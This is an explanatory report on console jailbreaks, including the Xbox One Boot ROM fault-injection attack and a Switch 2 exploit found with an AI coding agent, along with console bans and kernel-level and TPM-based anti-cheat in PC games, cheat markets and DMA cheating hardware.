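Nobody appears to have publicly broken the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust since Sony launched the console in 2013. Hackers have attacked the software after it starts, for example through the web browser or the network connection, and Sony has fixed many of these flaws with updates, but not all. GamesRadar+'s *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars* (2026) describes an attack through an old Star Wars game that still gave full control of the kernel on the latest PlayStation 4 software in January 2026. Second-hand prices for the game had risen sharply because people hoped the attack would also work on recent PlayStation 5 software. It didn't, because Sony had blocked the second part of the attack in versions dating from 2023.

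The PlayStation 5's Boot ROM keys may have leaked. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* (2026) reports that on 31 December 2025, people who study PlayStation hardware began discussing files said to contain them. When Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* covered the story, Sony had made no statement and the keys had not been confirmed as authentic.

If the keys are genuine, Sony can't replace them in existing consoles because they are fixed in the processor. Hackers could use them to decrypt the bootloader and study it for flaws. But to make the console accept an altered bootloader, an attacker would also need Sony's private signing key or an error in the signature check, so Tom's Hardware did not expect the leak to produce a jailbreak by itself.

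The PS5 jailbreak that became public on 29 September 2026 combined a browser flaw with a kernel flaw, according to a post quoted in HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* (2026). It did not attack the Boot ROM. It worked on system versions 7.00 to 13.60. According to Bauer's *Neuer PS5-Jailbreak trifft selbst aktuelle Konsolen* (2026), Sony released version 13.60 in late July and the update that stopped the attack on 16 September, 13 days before the jailbreak became public.

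TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) pointed out that consoles without the update, including most of those on sale in shops, were still vulnerable. Users reported that modified consoles could run copies of recent games, including one released two weeks earlier. Bauer notes that these reports came from the jailbreaking community and that other users had crashes.

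Sony then used its online service to encourage owners to update, and by 17 October it required version 14.10 for online access (Frank, *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?*, 2026). Two days later, a hacker known as Gezine posted a video that appeared to show kernel access on that version too. Gezine did not publish the method but suggested that disclosure would come later. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) explains that running copied games would also require a new attack on the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel. No such attack had appeared, and the only public hypervisor attack that Prado mentions works on versions 1 and 2 of the system software.

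By 3 December, Sony had issued its fourth PS5 firmware update in six weeks. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reports that the known jailbreaks worked only on older versions, and that a hacker had just warned players not to update. So an owner can keep a jailbreak working by not updating, but may have to give up online play and newer games.

### The Xbox Series and Switch 2

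The Xbox Series consoles, launched in 2020, have had fewer public breaks. Prado reports that in 2024 researchers published an attack on the kernel of the system that runs apps on both the Series consoles and the Xbox One. Prado lists no public break of the Series consoles' Boot ROM, but does list one for the original Xbox One in 2026. Microsoft also lets owners run home-made software through an official developer mode, as Clubic's *La Switch 2 déjà piratée* notes, so amateur developers have less reason to attack the console.

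Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in June 2025. That month a researcher got the console to display custom content, and in July 2026 Gezine revealed a flaw that gave control of a single application, according to Buzzarena's *Il demande à Codex de jailbreak la Switch 2*. The first public software jailbreak of the wider system followed on 22 October 2026. Sammy Hajhamid developed it over about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

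Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026) describes how Hajhamid connected the AI agent to an original Switch and a Switch 2 so that it could send commands and see the screen. When a test crashed a console, an automatic switch pressed the power button, so the agent could keep trying ideas without someone restarting the machine. The agent first tried the browser, without success, and then found an error in a programming app from Nintendo's online shop. Hajhamid combined this error with a flaw in the part of the system that manages files.

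The jailbreak did not reach the kernel, and owners had to repeat it after every restart. It let people modify games and extract their files, but Le Comptoir du Hardware reports that the original version could not run copied commercial games. Nintendo quickly removed the programming app from its shop, and within three weeks it issued an update that reportedly fixed the flaw in the system.

Nintendo did not mention the repair in its notes. The evidence for it comes from OatmealDome, an independent researcher whose findings appear in KultureGeek's *Nintendo bloque le jailbreak de la Switch 2*. The flaws in individual games remain, but attackers can no longer use them to control the rest of the system. A later claim that someone had broken the updated software was apparently mistaken. According to NewsBreak's *Switch 2 Firmware 23.5.0 Has Apparently Been Hacked*, Gezine pointed out that the files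 involved came from a game cartridge.

The update also had less effect on copying than on modifying consoles. Infobae's *Así es como está Nintendo frenando la piratería y las emulaciones* (2026) cites a specialist account's finding that the update added no new master encryption key, so people could still copy ordinary cartridges. Downloaded games were better protected because getting them required Nintendo's servers. Nothing could recall the files people had already extracted. KultureGeek reports that Switch 2 emulators for PC could run a Zelda game only days after its release. One person with a vulnerable console may be enough to supply a copy to everyone else.

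### How console bans work and go wrong

Nintendo gives each Switch cartridge a unique code. Some devices can copy a game together with its code, so the same code may appear on two consoles at once. Nintendo treats this as a sign of piracy, but the duplicate code does not show which player has the copy. Engadget's *Switch 2 user warns about accidental ban after playing preowned game cards* describes a buyer who lost online access the day after installing updates for second-hand games. Somebody had apparently copied the cartridges before selling them. Nintendo lifted the ban after the buyer sent proof of purchase.

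Players have also reported bans without any cartridge problem. On 5 September 2026, Switch 2 owners in several countries began receiving a message that Nintendo had permanently banned their consoles. Many had used only genuine games. One support agent blamed illegal software, but others later attributed the bans to a temporary system fault. By the following Monday, owners were reporting that their access had returned, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault*.

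Nintendo gave no public explanation at the time and did not disclose how many consoles it had banned. *Nintendo sta bannando le console Switch 2* (2026) gives the only available figure, a player's count of at least 150 complaints on one Chinese social network. This is not enough to estimate the number of bans, because nobody verified the complaints and the count leaves out owners who complained elsewhere or not at all. There is also too little information to estimate the number of bans in June 2025, when Nintendo blocked consoles that had used a device for running copied games. Without knowing how many bans Nintendo issued and how many it later reversed, outsiders can't calculate how often it bans consoles by mistake.

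The cost of a ban depends heavily on how the owner uses the console. For a Switch 2, the main effects are:

| What the owner uses | Player who buys digital games and plays online | Player who uses complete games on cartridges offline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer and voice chat | Loses both | Loses nothing they use |
| Games bought from the online shop | Cannot download them again | Has few or none |
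| Cartridges that require a download | Cannot install the games | Does not use them |
| Cartridges that contain the whole game | Can still play offline | Can still play |
| System and game updates | Loses new features and fixes | May have avoided them already to keep a jailbreak |

A player who mainly plays online could therefore lose most of the console's value. Opening another account does not help, because the ban applies to the machine. Sony can ban the account as well as the console, according to HotHardware. But someone who wants both a jailbreak and online play can buy a second console and keep it unmodified. The ban then costs them at most about the price of the second console, around €500 for a Switch 2, plus any purchases they cannot transfer.

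Console makers can put some pressure on offline players to update by requiring recent system software for new games. Grand Theft Auto VI reportedly needs PlayStation 5 version 14.10, and even the boxed edition contains a download code instead of a disc. An owner who stays on older software to keep a jailbreak may have to do without the game, whether or not Sony has banned the console. But the owner can still play everything that already works, because the console does not need Sony's permission each time it starts.

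Nintendo has also changed its terms to let it disable a Switch completely if the owner runs pirated games or modifications. This would affect offline players too, but Nintendo has little opportunity to detect a modification or send the disabling command if the console never connects to the internet. According to *Nintendo sta bannando le console Switch 2*, the European Union does not allow Nintendo to block the entire machine, because it belongs to the buyer.

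## The Xbox One, unbroken in public for twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and no one publicly broke the hardware its security depends on until more than twelve years later. Owners of the rival PlayStation 4 took control of their consoles much sooner by combining a browser flaw with a kernel flaw, a method ironPeak describes. The Xbox One's longer record makes it the strongest example of a cheap, mass-produced device staying secure against its own owners. According to TechSpot, Xbox engineers called it the most secure product Microsoft had ever made.

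### Designing against the owner

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the console's security, explained the design in public talks in 2019. In one of them, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), he started from the assumption that the console could not trust any data it read from its flash memory, its hard drive or even its DRAM, the working memory that holds running programs.

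*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), by 3mdeb, a firmware company whose founder spoke at the same event, explains Microsoft's reasoning. The attacker is the console's owner, who can replace any part outside the main processor with an imitation and connect equipment to any of the processor's pins. Microsoft therefore trusted only the processor, whose circuits were too small to alter economically.

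Microsoft also wanted modifying a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that an owner who wanted free games would save little or nothing. Chen left out of consideration attackers willing to spend thousands of dollars on the equipment that chip makers use to analyse their own products, though he knew they existed. He described one group that had bought several Xboxes, removed the layers of a chip one at a time and worked out where to drill.

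The $600 target offers less protection against a class break, because only the first attacker has to pay for the expensive equipment.

### Layers that Microsoft could replace

A small security processor inside the main chip starts first and controls the rest of the start-up. It records a hash of each stage in registers like those of a TPM. It also blocks outdated software, using a record kept in fuses that nobody can reset. The fuses are meant to stop owners from getting round updates by reinstalling old signed programs, as they did on the first Xbox.

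The security processor also controls which special features a console may use. Xbox One Research's *Devkits* explains that most of the consoles Microsoft supplies to game developers began as ordinary retail machines. A signed certificate tied to one console's identity unlocks the special features, so it should not work if copied to another console.

Microsoft divided up the encryption keys so that one successful attack would reveal as little as possible. Each key is available only at the start-up stage that needs it, and later stages cannot reach it. The keys also change between versions of the system, according to Gaasedelen's summary of his research in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Someone who took control of one version could not automatically decrypt the next.

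Once the console is running, a hypervisor keeps apps and games in separate virtual machines, so taking control of an app does not give an attacker control of a game. Each update replaces the entire protected part of the system, and the console checks that part at each start, so restarting should remove any changes an attacker has made.

In *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a forum discussion started by the user crtasm, commenter Mike Hearn explains how updates support this design. If someone finds a flaw in any replaceable layer, Microsoft can fix it and have its servers refuse consoles that lack the fix. This gives owners who stay offline no reason to update. In June 2013, however, Microsoft said every Xbox One would have to connect to the internet once every 24 hours, according to ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History*. The requirement would have worked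 much like an operating licence, but Microsoft dropped it after a severe backlash.

The 2024 attack on the kernel of the system that runs apps tested these layers. It gave control of only one virtual machine, which owners could already control through Microsoft's official developer mode, according to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. One of the attack's developers said it was not a jailbreak. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app the attack used, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

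The same group also found a way to copy games. A newer system version blocked its first method, but the group found a second that worked on that version too. One of the kernel attack's developers later said they had not expected to reach decrypted games from the app system. So "unbroken" is accurate for the hardware, but no longer quite accurate for the games it was supposed to protect.

### The code that Microsoft could not replace

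The exception to all this was the security processor's Boot ROM. Microsoft kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes, and wrote it in-house. According to Hearn, it contained no bugs that an attacker could exploit.

The remaining method of attack was fault injection, which had already defeated the Xbox 360. Microsoft disabled the signals that show how far start-up has progressed, so an attacker could not easily tell when to inject a fault. The Boot ROM checked that its steps had run in the right order and ran some of them with restricted access to the rest of the chip.

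It also paused for random lengths of time. Suppose a fault works only at one moment during start-up, and a random pause makes that moment equally likely to fall at any of 100 times. An attacker who always aims for the same time will then succeed in about one start-up in 100, however precise the equipment.

### Two faults in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented a successful attack on the Boot ROM at the RE//verse 2026 conference. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, he briefly disturbed the chip's voltage twice during one start-up. The first disturbance disabled a protection that separates areas of memory, and the second made the security processor run code he supplied.

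Both faults took effect before the processor had prepared its keys or checked a signature, so Gaasedelen could decrypt all the later software and run altered versions of it. Dividing the keys between stages did not help, because he controlled the first stage and all the others follow from it.

Each fault worked about 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that both work in one start-up is:

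*p* = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The chance of at least one success in *n* start-ups is one minus the chance that every one of them fails:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Start-ups attempted | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 30,000 | About 95% |
| 46,000 | About 99% |

A machine can make these attempts unattended. If each took one second, 10,000 would take just under three hours and 30,000 a little over eight. These odds apply only after the attacker has found the right timing, which took millions more runs. At the same speed, each million would take about 12 days.

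Requiring a second fault cut the attacker's odds of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Requiring a third, with the same success rate, would have cut them to one in a million. But better timing would improve the attacker's odds on every fault. If each fault worked 10% of the time, the odds of two working would rise to 1 in 100.

Hearn adds that to get the Boot ROM's code, someone had to photograph the chip with a scanning electron microscope and convert the images into data. This is close to the laboratory work that Chen had set aside as too expensive for a games pirate. Only one person had to do it, and the result was the same for every console with that chip.

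A single post on DEV Community puts the cost of the attack's hardware at under $10, which presumably covers only the parts attached to the console, not the research. If that is roughly right, repeating the attack costs far less than Microsoft's $600 target. But Hearn doubts that anyone will sell a modchip based on the attack, because selling one would be illegal and it would work only on the oldest consoles. It might also need a long series of attempts each time the owner turned the console on.

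Gaasedelen may have succeeded well before he announced it. ConsoleMods Wiki credits a user called Doom, Gaasedelen's nickname, with running code in the Boot ROM on 12 May of a year no later than 2024. If so, the hardware lasted at most ten and a half years, and the publication date overstates how long it was secure, as it does for the iPhone's A12 chip.

### The consoles that remain vulnerable

KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X or the newer Series consoles. In crtasm's discussion, people who watched the talk say it works only on the first version of the chip, which would make the vulnerable group smaller still. Microsoft had designed some protection against faults, but it was not ready for the first consoles and was turned on in later production. The Xbox One X also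 splits security work between two processor cores.

Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) confirms that no update can repair the affected consoles, because the weakness is in the silicon. Microsoft can still partly protect its online service. Hearn points out that an attacker who hides altered software from the servers still cannot hide that the console is a 2013 model. Microsoft could exclude all such consoles, but that would also lock out every honest owner, much as revoking a batch key would.

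This attack has not worked on the later models, but one designed for them might. Gaasedelen's work has made such an attack easier to attempt, because other researchers now know much more about how the console starts.

### Better engineering or weaker motives

Few people may have wanted to break the Xbox One. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that this lack of interest protected the console more than its design did. Almost all its games were also on PC, where people could copy them without attacking a console. For $19, owners could turn on an official developer mode and run home-made software and emulators, which imitate older consoles. The community interested in attacking the Xbox One shrank over the years.

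These explanations have gaps. A few games, including Halo 5, never came to PC, and a PC copy doesn't help someone who wants to cheat against other Xbox players. According to users in crtasm's discussion, developer mode gave software less memory than games had, required official identification and was unavailable on consoles that Microsoft had banned.

Official access may even help attackers. ConsoleMods Wiki lists three attacks that gained administrator access in developer mode, though none reached the Boot ROM. Sources disagree about whether the PlayStation 3's support for Linux at launch helped attackers. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* says that Linux created a community of researchers who were already examining the console's hypervisor. A commenter on Hacker News thinks Linux delayed the break, because those researchers spent years on the hypervisor when there was an easier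 way in.

Another Hacker News commenter says that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 were eager to break its successor but were "outgunned". The commenter gives no evidence, but the wiki shows that people published smaller attacks on the Xbox One over many years. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, also gives some support to the engineering explanation. It traces well-known cases, including game modchips, to implementation errors and to the overall security design. A console with fewer such errors should stay unbroken longer, even if just as many people attack it.

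The PlayStation 4 is the same age as the Xbox One, but attackers broke its software much sooner. Either explanation could account for the difference, because Sony offered no developer mode comparable to Microsoft's.

Comparing versions of the Xbox One would be more useful. They run the same games and have the same developer mode, so the motives for attacking them are similar. If skilled researchers failed to break the later chips after spending as long on them as Gaasedelen spent on the first, the difference would probably be due to engineering. But researchers rarely publish their failures, so outsiders do not know how many people studied the original Boot ROM, for how long, or why they stopped.

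People have a strong motive to break the Switch 2, because it has popular games that are not available on PC. According to a participant in crtasm's discussion, its security hardware also runs the same instructions on two cores and compares the results, which should reveal a fault that affects only one core. The 2026 jailbreak did not reach the kernel. If the Switch 2's hardware also lasts a decade, lack of interest will be a much less plausible explanation than it is for the Xbox One.

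For now, the attack itself is stronger evidence of good engineering than the twelve years without a public break. Microsoft made the attack difficult, requiring two faults and millions of runs to get the timing right. The twelve years also depend heavily on how many capable people tried, and weak motives probably meant that few were willing to put in the effort.

### One researcher with enough time

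Microsoft's $600 target could not deter attackers who were not trying to save money on games. In icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, one such researcher describes returning to the 2005 console after seven years as a professional security engineer. He had found nothing significant in the hypervisor before and wanted to see whether his new skills would make the difference.

Commenters say that Gaasedelen once worked in Microsoft's security response centre, and one wondered whether inside knowledge had helped him. Another replied that the attack required no inside knowledge, because Chen's public talk had covered nearly all of the security system.

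Semiconductor Engineering considers the work far beyond what most development teams could repeat, but one person led it, using consoles that anyone could buy. He could choose the oldest and least protected version, and after a failed attempt he only had to restart the console. An iPhone erases its protected data after too many wrong passcodes, but the Xbox One evidently allowed millions of failed start-ups. A limit would have made the attack harder, but a faulty power supply could then have disabled an honest owner's console.

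## Kernel anti-cheat and its use of the TPM

Microsoft chose every chip in the Xbox One, but the publisher of a PC game controls neither the player's hardware nor the other programs on the machine. Many publishers therefore install anti-cheat software with the game. Kernel anti-cheat runs with the operating system's highest privileges, and some publishers now combine it with a TPM and secure boot. The CNAS reports cite games' use of the TPM as a precedent for AI chips, but remote attestation is only one of several ways a game can use a TPM.

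### What a cheat reads

In an online shooter, the server sends each player's PC the positions of opponents, often including some hidden behind walls, because the PC needs them in advance to draw an opponent the moment they step into view. The server can withhold the positions of distant opponents, but not of those about to come round a corner.

An online shooter keeps players' positions in memory, where a cheat can read them. A wallhack uses them to show opponents through walls, and an aimbot uses them to point the cheater's gun at opponents. These two are by far the most popular cheats in online shooters, according to *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the University of Birmingham.

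On Windows, ordinary programs run in user mode and need permission to read another program's memory. The kernel and its drivers, which control the hardware, have far fewer restrictions. An anti-cheat program in user mode has no more privileges than the cheat, so the cheat can hide from it or interfere with it. An anti-cheat driver in the kernel can block the cheat's access to the game's memory.

The kernel also gives publishers an unusual advantage over the PC's owner. Modern versions of Windows normally load only signed drivers, and anti-cheat companies can get Microsoft's signature while cheat sellers can't. An owner could run an altered copy of Windows, but Collins and colleagues point out that a cheat requiring one is impractical to sell, because sellers need a product that customers can simply download. Cheat developers instead used signed drivers with known flaws to get their own code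 into the kernel.

### From start-up to the server

Riot Games, which makes the shooter Valorant, loads the driver for its Vanguard anti-cheat system when Windows starts, and the driver keeps running whether or not anyone is playing. Of the 11 games that Collins and colleagues tested in late 2023, only Valorant did this. Riot says a cheat has a better chance of hiding if it loads first, so Vanguard tries to protect the Windows kernel as soon as possible.

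Most other systems start when the game does. By then, a cheat may already have entered the kernel, made its changes and removed the driver it used, so the anti-cheat driver searches the kernel's memory for code that does not belong to any properly loaded driver. Many systems also refuse to start the game if Windows is in a test mode that accepts unapproved drivers, or if a driver with a known flaw is present.

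During play, the software hashes the game's files and compares the results with approved values. It may also repeat the check on parts of the game's memory, block other programs from reading that memory, and scan running programs for known cheats. The hashes resemble the measurements in an attestation, but the program that takes them runs on the cheater's own PC. Its developers make the code hard to understand so that cheat developers take longer to find and disable the checks.

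The publisher's server can look for cheating without trusting the PC. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) describes models for Call of Duty that analyse players' aim, movement, reaction times and connection delays. However, servers can detect only statistical anomalies, according to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating in Online Multiplayer Games* (2025). A player who uses a wallhack but aims by hand may look much like a skilled player. The review also notes that good results often require large sets of labelled examples, which smaller studios may not have.

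When a publisher detects a cheat, it may ban the player immediately or delay the ban so the cheat's developer can't tell what gave it away. Activision sometimes makes a cheater's weapons harmless and studies the player before banning them. It said it had disrupted over 55,000 cheaters with such measures in August 2025.

### Three uses of the TPM and secure boot

A publisher can use the TPM to identify a PC. Like console makers, publishers ban machines as well as accounts, but they typically identify a PC by the serial numbers of several components. Cheaters use programs called spoofers to report false numbers. A TPM's endorsement key is harder to fake if the server requires proof that the TPM holds the private half. If anti-cheat software only reads the public half, a spoofer can supply a different one. Identifying a PC, even reliably, doesn't show what software it is running.

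The second use does not need a TPM. The anti-cheat software queries Windows to check whether secure boot is on. Secure boot makes it harder to load a cheat before Windows, but a cheat that does load first may be able to falsify the result.

In remote attestation, the TPM signs a quote and a server checks it, so the publisher does not have to trust what Windows reports about its own startup. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), for Season 05 Reloaded, gives this as the reason the company chose remote checks over local ones.

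The three best-known publishers of kernel anti-cheat describe quite different arrangements.

| System | Hardware identity for bans | Secure boot | Remote check of a TPM quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot's Vanguard | Used for restrictions, but Riot does not describe the TPM's role | Apparently checked on the PC | None described |
| EA's Javelin | TPM's role not described | Required for Battlefield 6, apparently checked on the PC | None described |
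| Activision's Ricochet | Uses the TPM to make spoofing harder | Required and checked remotely | Yes, by Microsoft's servers |

Riot's December 2025 account of Vanguard discusses secure boot and memory protection but does not mention a TPM quote. This omission matters for the CNAS primer, whose only source on games is an article about Riot. Vanguard may well use the TPM in ways Riot keeps private, but on the public evidence it is a precedent for a PC that checks itself and reports the result.

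EA requires secure boot for Battlefield 6 on PC (*SECURE BOOT INFORMATION*, 2025). The game's system requirements also listed TPM 2.0, but a month after launch one of EA's community managers indicated that EA was not yet enforcing this (EA_Leeuw, *Battlefield 6*). EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) says that the company introduced TPM 2.0 requirements for the game, but not what Javelin does with the chip.

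According to a Call of Duty notice published by Blizzard, Ricochet uses the TPM to protect certain data and make it inaccessible if the system changes, which hinders spoofing. Ricochet also uses the TPM to attest the PC's state to a server. This attestation is the clearest public example of remote attestation in a PC game, and Activision introduced it only in November 2025, after both CNAS reports.

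### Call of Duty's remote check

Activision required TPM 2.0 and secure boot for the beta of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 in October 2025. It added remote attestation when the full game launched on 14 November, using Microsoft's Azure Attestation service. In January 2026 it announced stronger attestation for Ranked Play, the game's most competitive mode, according to Parreno (2026), in *RICOCHET Adds “Cloud-Based Attestation” To Call of Duty*.

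Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), published in June, extended the consequences of failing the check to other modes. Players who fail can still play, but only in one selected mode each in Black Ops 7 and Warzone. They meet only other players who have failed, never console players. If one member of a group fails, the restriction applies to the whole group, so a cheater can't avoid it by joining a friend who has an approved PC.

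The check covers only how the PC started. A cheat can load afterwards, so Activision still needs the kernel driver and the models on its servers. Attestation supports the driver by giving some assurance that nothing took control of the PC before Windows did.

That assurance also depends on the verifier. In September 2025, the *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* for the beta said that remote verification would prevent anyone from bypassing or spoofing the protections. On 9 June 2026, Nick Peterson of Riot Games wrote that Azure Attestation had, until recently, accepted false measurements in some circumstances. Malicious start-up software could make secure boot appear to be on when it was off. PCGamesN's *Activision shuts down claims that Call of Duty's upgraded anti-cheat can be bypassed* quotes his post and Activision's reply that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Microsoft stated in its advisory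 that customers had to take action to resolve it, and Activision's reply did not mention any such action.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-45642* (2026) lists the flaw's official severity score as only 3.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs physical access and high privileges. These requirements are serious obstacles to attacking another person's PC, but a player who cheats on their own PC already meets both.

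### What cheats cost

Selling cheats is legal in most countries, so sellers advertise openly and outsiders can compare prices. Collins and colleagues used these prices to test whether better anti-cheat software makes cheating more expensive. They ran 14 tests against each of the 11 games, such as altering a game file or trying to inject code, and ranked the games by how well they responded. They then collected cheat prices from 21 websites and, for 37 days, tracked whether sellers on nine sites reported that their cheats were working.

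The ranking and the price of cheats had a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring this gives 0.90, so differences in the ranking account for about 90% of the variation in average price between games. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with price (−0.101). Cheats for better-protected games also worked less of the time (−0.765), though there were exceptions:

| Game | Where the anti-cheat ran | Rank out of 11 | Average time cheats worked | Cheats tracked |
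|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50.0% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 9 (joint) | 86.2% | 11 |
| Battlefield 1 | Almost entirely on the server | 11 | 98.0% | 3 |

The price result is stronger evidence than publishers' own statistics, but it comes from only 11 games. Prices varied so much between sellers that the pattern became clear only after Collins and colleagues averaged them for each game. The tests also left out behaviour models on servers and cheats that use special hardware. Overwatch 2 ranked above two games with kernel anti-cheat, partly because Blizzard banned accounts more readily and required a new phone number for each one. Some of the effect on price may come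 from these penalties for getting caught rather than from the kernel driver.

Despite higher prices, cheaters willing to pay or change supplier could almost always play. Although the average Valorant cheat worked only half the time, at least one cheat for the game worked throughout the 37 days. The same was true of every other game except Rainbow Six Siege.

These results date from 2023, when Ricochet detected none of the tests that involved the kernel and did not ban hardware. In August 2026 alone, Activision issued more than 70,000 new hardware bans, according to Kicevski's (2026) *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight Against an $8.5 Billion Cheat Economy*. Repeating the Birmingham tests would show whether Ricochet's new checks have moved it up the ranking. EA says that cheat subscriptions now average $20 to $150 a month but does not explain which cheats this covers, so we can't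 tell from this whether prices have risen since the Birmingham study found a range of $10 to $240.

Estimates of the whole market differ widely. Collins and colleagues estimated yearly sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million by multiplying visits to 80 sites by average prices and by the usual share of online shop visitors who buy, 0.7% to 4%. Payment records from a court case suggested that this method could underestimate sales, as one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game when the upper estimate was 3,699. Kicevski cites the threat intelligence company Intorqa's figure of about $3.5 billion a year for subscriptions across 15 games, nearly 50 times the upper estimate from Collins and colleagues. The Collins study left out Asian sites and private forums, but this may not explain such a large gap, and Kicevski does not say how Intorqa made its estimate.

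### What publishers count

EA_Leeuw reported that Javelin blocked 2.39 million cheat attempts in Battlefield 6's first month. That figure counts attempts, not cheaters. During the earlier open beta, EA blocked over 1.2 million attempts and removed "tens of thousands" of cheaters, or at least 12 blocked attempts per cheater removed. EA also seems to define an attempt broadly, since Gameranx quotes its description of an earlier beta total as attempts to cheat "or tamper with anti-cheat controls". By September 2026, EA had counted 26.7 million prevented attempts in a year across 20 games, again without defining an attempt. A rise in such a figure could come from better detection, more cheating or more games.

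EA prefers a measure it calls the Match Infection Rate, its estimate of the chance that at least one cheater affected a match. In the week after launch the rate was about 2%, or one match in 50. This is more useful than a count of attempts because it measures what players experience. But it depends on EA recognising cheaters, through its own detection or players' reports, and a careful cheater may escape both.

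Activision reported that nearly 99% of matches in the Black Ops 7 beta were free of cheaters, and that it typically detected a cheater in under three matches. PCGamesN misreported this as less than 1% of cheaters getting into a match, which is a much stronger claim. The 99% figure also isn't evidence that remote attestation works, because Activision didn't introduce it until the full game launched.

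Larger matches are more likely to include a cheater, so we also can't conclude that Call of Duty had half as many cheaters as Battlefield. If one player in 3,000 cheats, about 0.4% of 12-player matches will contain a cheater, compared with 2.1% of 64-player matches.

EA also tracked 190 cheat programs, devices, sellers and their communities, and said that 183 of them had announced problems since launch. The problems could be anything from one failed feature to a complete shutdown. Cheats often recover. In the Birmingham study, five cheats went offline after an update to The Finals but returned within a week.

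During the Battlefield 6 beta, the share of players with secure boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, while the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%. The rise in fair matches is consistent with secure boot helping, but EA was also improving its detection at the time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of secure boot or the TPM. EA_Leeuw says people can get around secure boot, but that doing so leaves signs that help EA find them.

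### Cheats on separate hardware

As kernel drivers got better at finding cheats on the gaming PC, some cheaters began running them on a second computer, where the anti-cheat driver can't detect them. They install a card in the gaming PC that reads the game's memory directly and passes the contents to the second computer. Riot calls this the most effective and expensive form of cheating.

Ordinary devices such as network cards use direct memory access (DMA) to transfer data quickly, so PCs restrict it rather than forbid it. A hardware component called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks each device's requests. The operating system assigns areas of memory to each device, and the IOMMU should block any attempt to reach memory outside those areas.

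Protection also has to cover the seconds before Windows starts, when the motherboard's firmware controls the computer. In December 2025, Riot disclosed that the firmware on some motherboards reported this early protection as active when it had not set up the IOMMU correctly. A DMA card could then put code into memory before Windows or Vanguard had loaded. Players who had turned on the right settings had no way to tell that the protection was not working.

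The flaw affected boards from Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock. CERT/CC credits Peterson and his colleague Mohamed Al-Sharifi with finding it, and says it notified Asus and ASRock on 14 August 2025, about four months before the disclosure. The manufacturers released firmware updates, which CERT/CC advised installing promptly wherever physical access is difficult to control. Cheating is such a case, because the attacker has physical access to the PC.

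A TPM quote would probably not have revealed the injected code, because a card that writes straight into memory bypasses the firmware's measurements.

Riot's Vanguard restricts accounts or PCs that show suspicious hardware behaviour or statistical anomalies, and may require their owners to install the new motherboard firmware before they can start Valorant. Riot says a restriction means that the PC's configuration is too similar to those cheaters use, not necessarily that it suspects the player of cheating. Riot was also considering requiring the update from everyone at the highest levels of play. EA has since added its own tools to detect and block DMA devices.

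### Objections from players

The most common complaint is that a game should not need so much control over a PC. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) compares four anti-cheat systems, including Vanguard, with rootkits, a type of malware that hides deep in the operating system. It argues that the difference is often small and that a kernel anti-cheat system could do severe damage if it became malicious.

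EA replies that it uses the kernel because it cannot otherwise detect external cheats. It says Javelin runs only while a protected game is running, and removes itself once the player has uninstalled all such games. Vanguard runs constantly, which is harder to defend on privacy grounds, but a driver that starts with the game gives cheats that loaded earlier more opportunity to hide. In *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) emphasise the security benefits and suggest that a computer is usually better defended while running Fortnite than at other times.

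Kernel software can also crash the whole PC, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually affects only that program. Sims, in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC*, points to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows PCs in 2024. EA reports a "stability error rate" below 1% but does not say whether this is a share of players, sessions or something else. It also says that in October 2025 it took no more than 48 hours to fix a conflict with an AMD graphics feature that had stopped 45,000 players from starting their games.

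Sims notes that remote attestation does not need access to the kernel, so it might allow publishers to use less intrusive software. But it raises a privacy concern, because the PC has to report to Microsoft's servers. Activision currently uses both remote attestation and kernel anti-cheat, so its players face both drawbacks.

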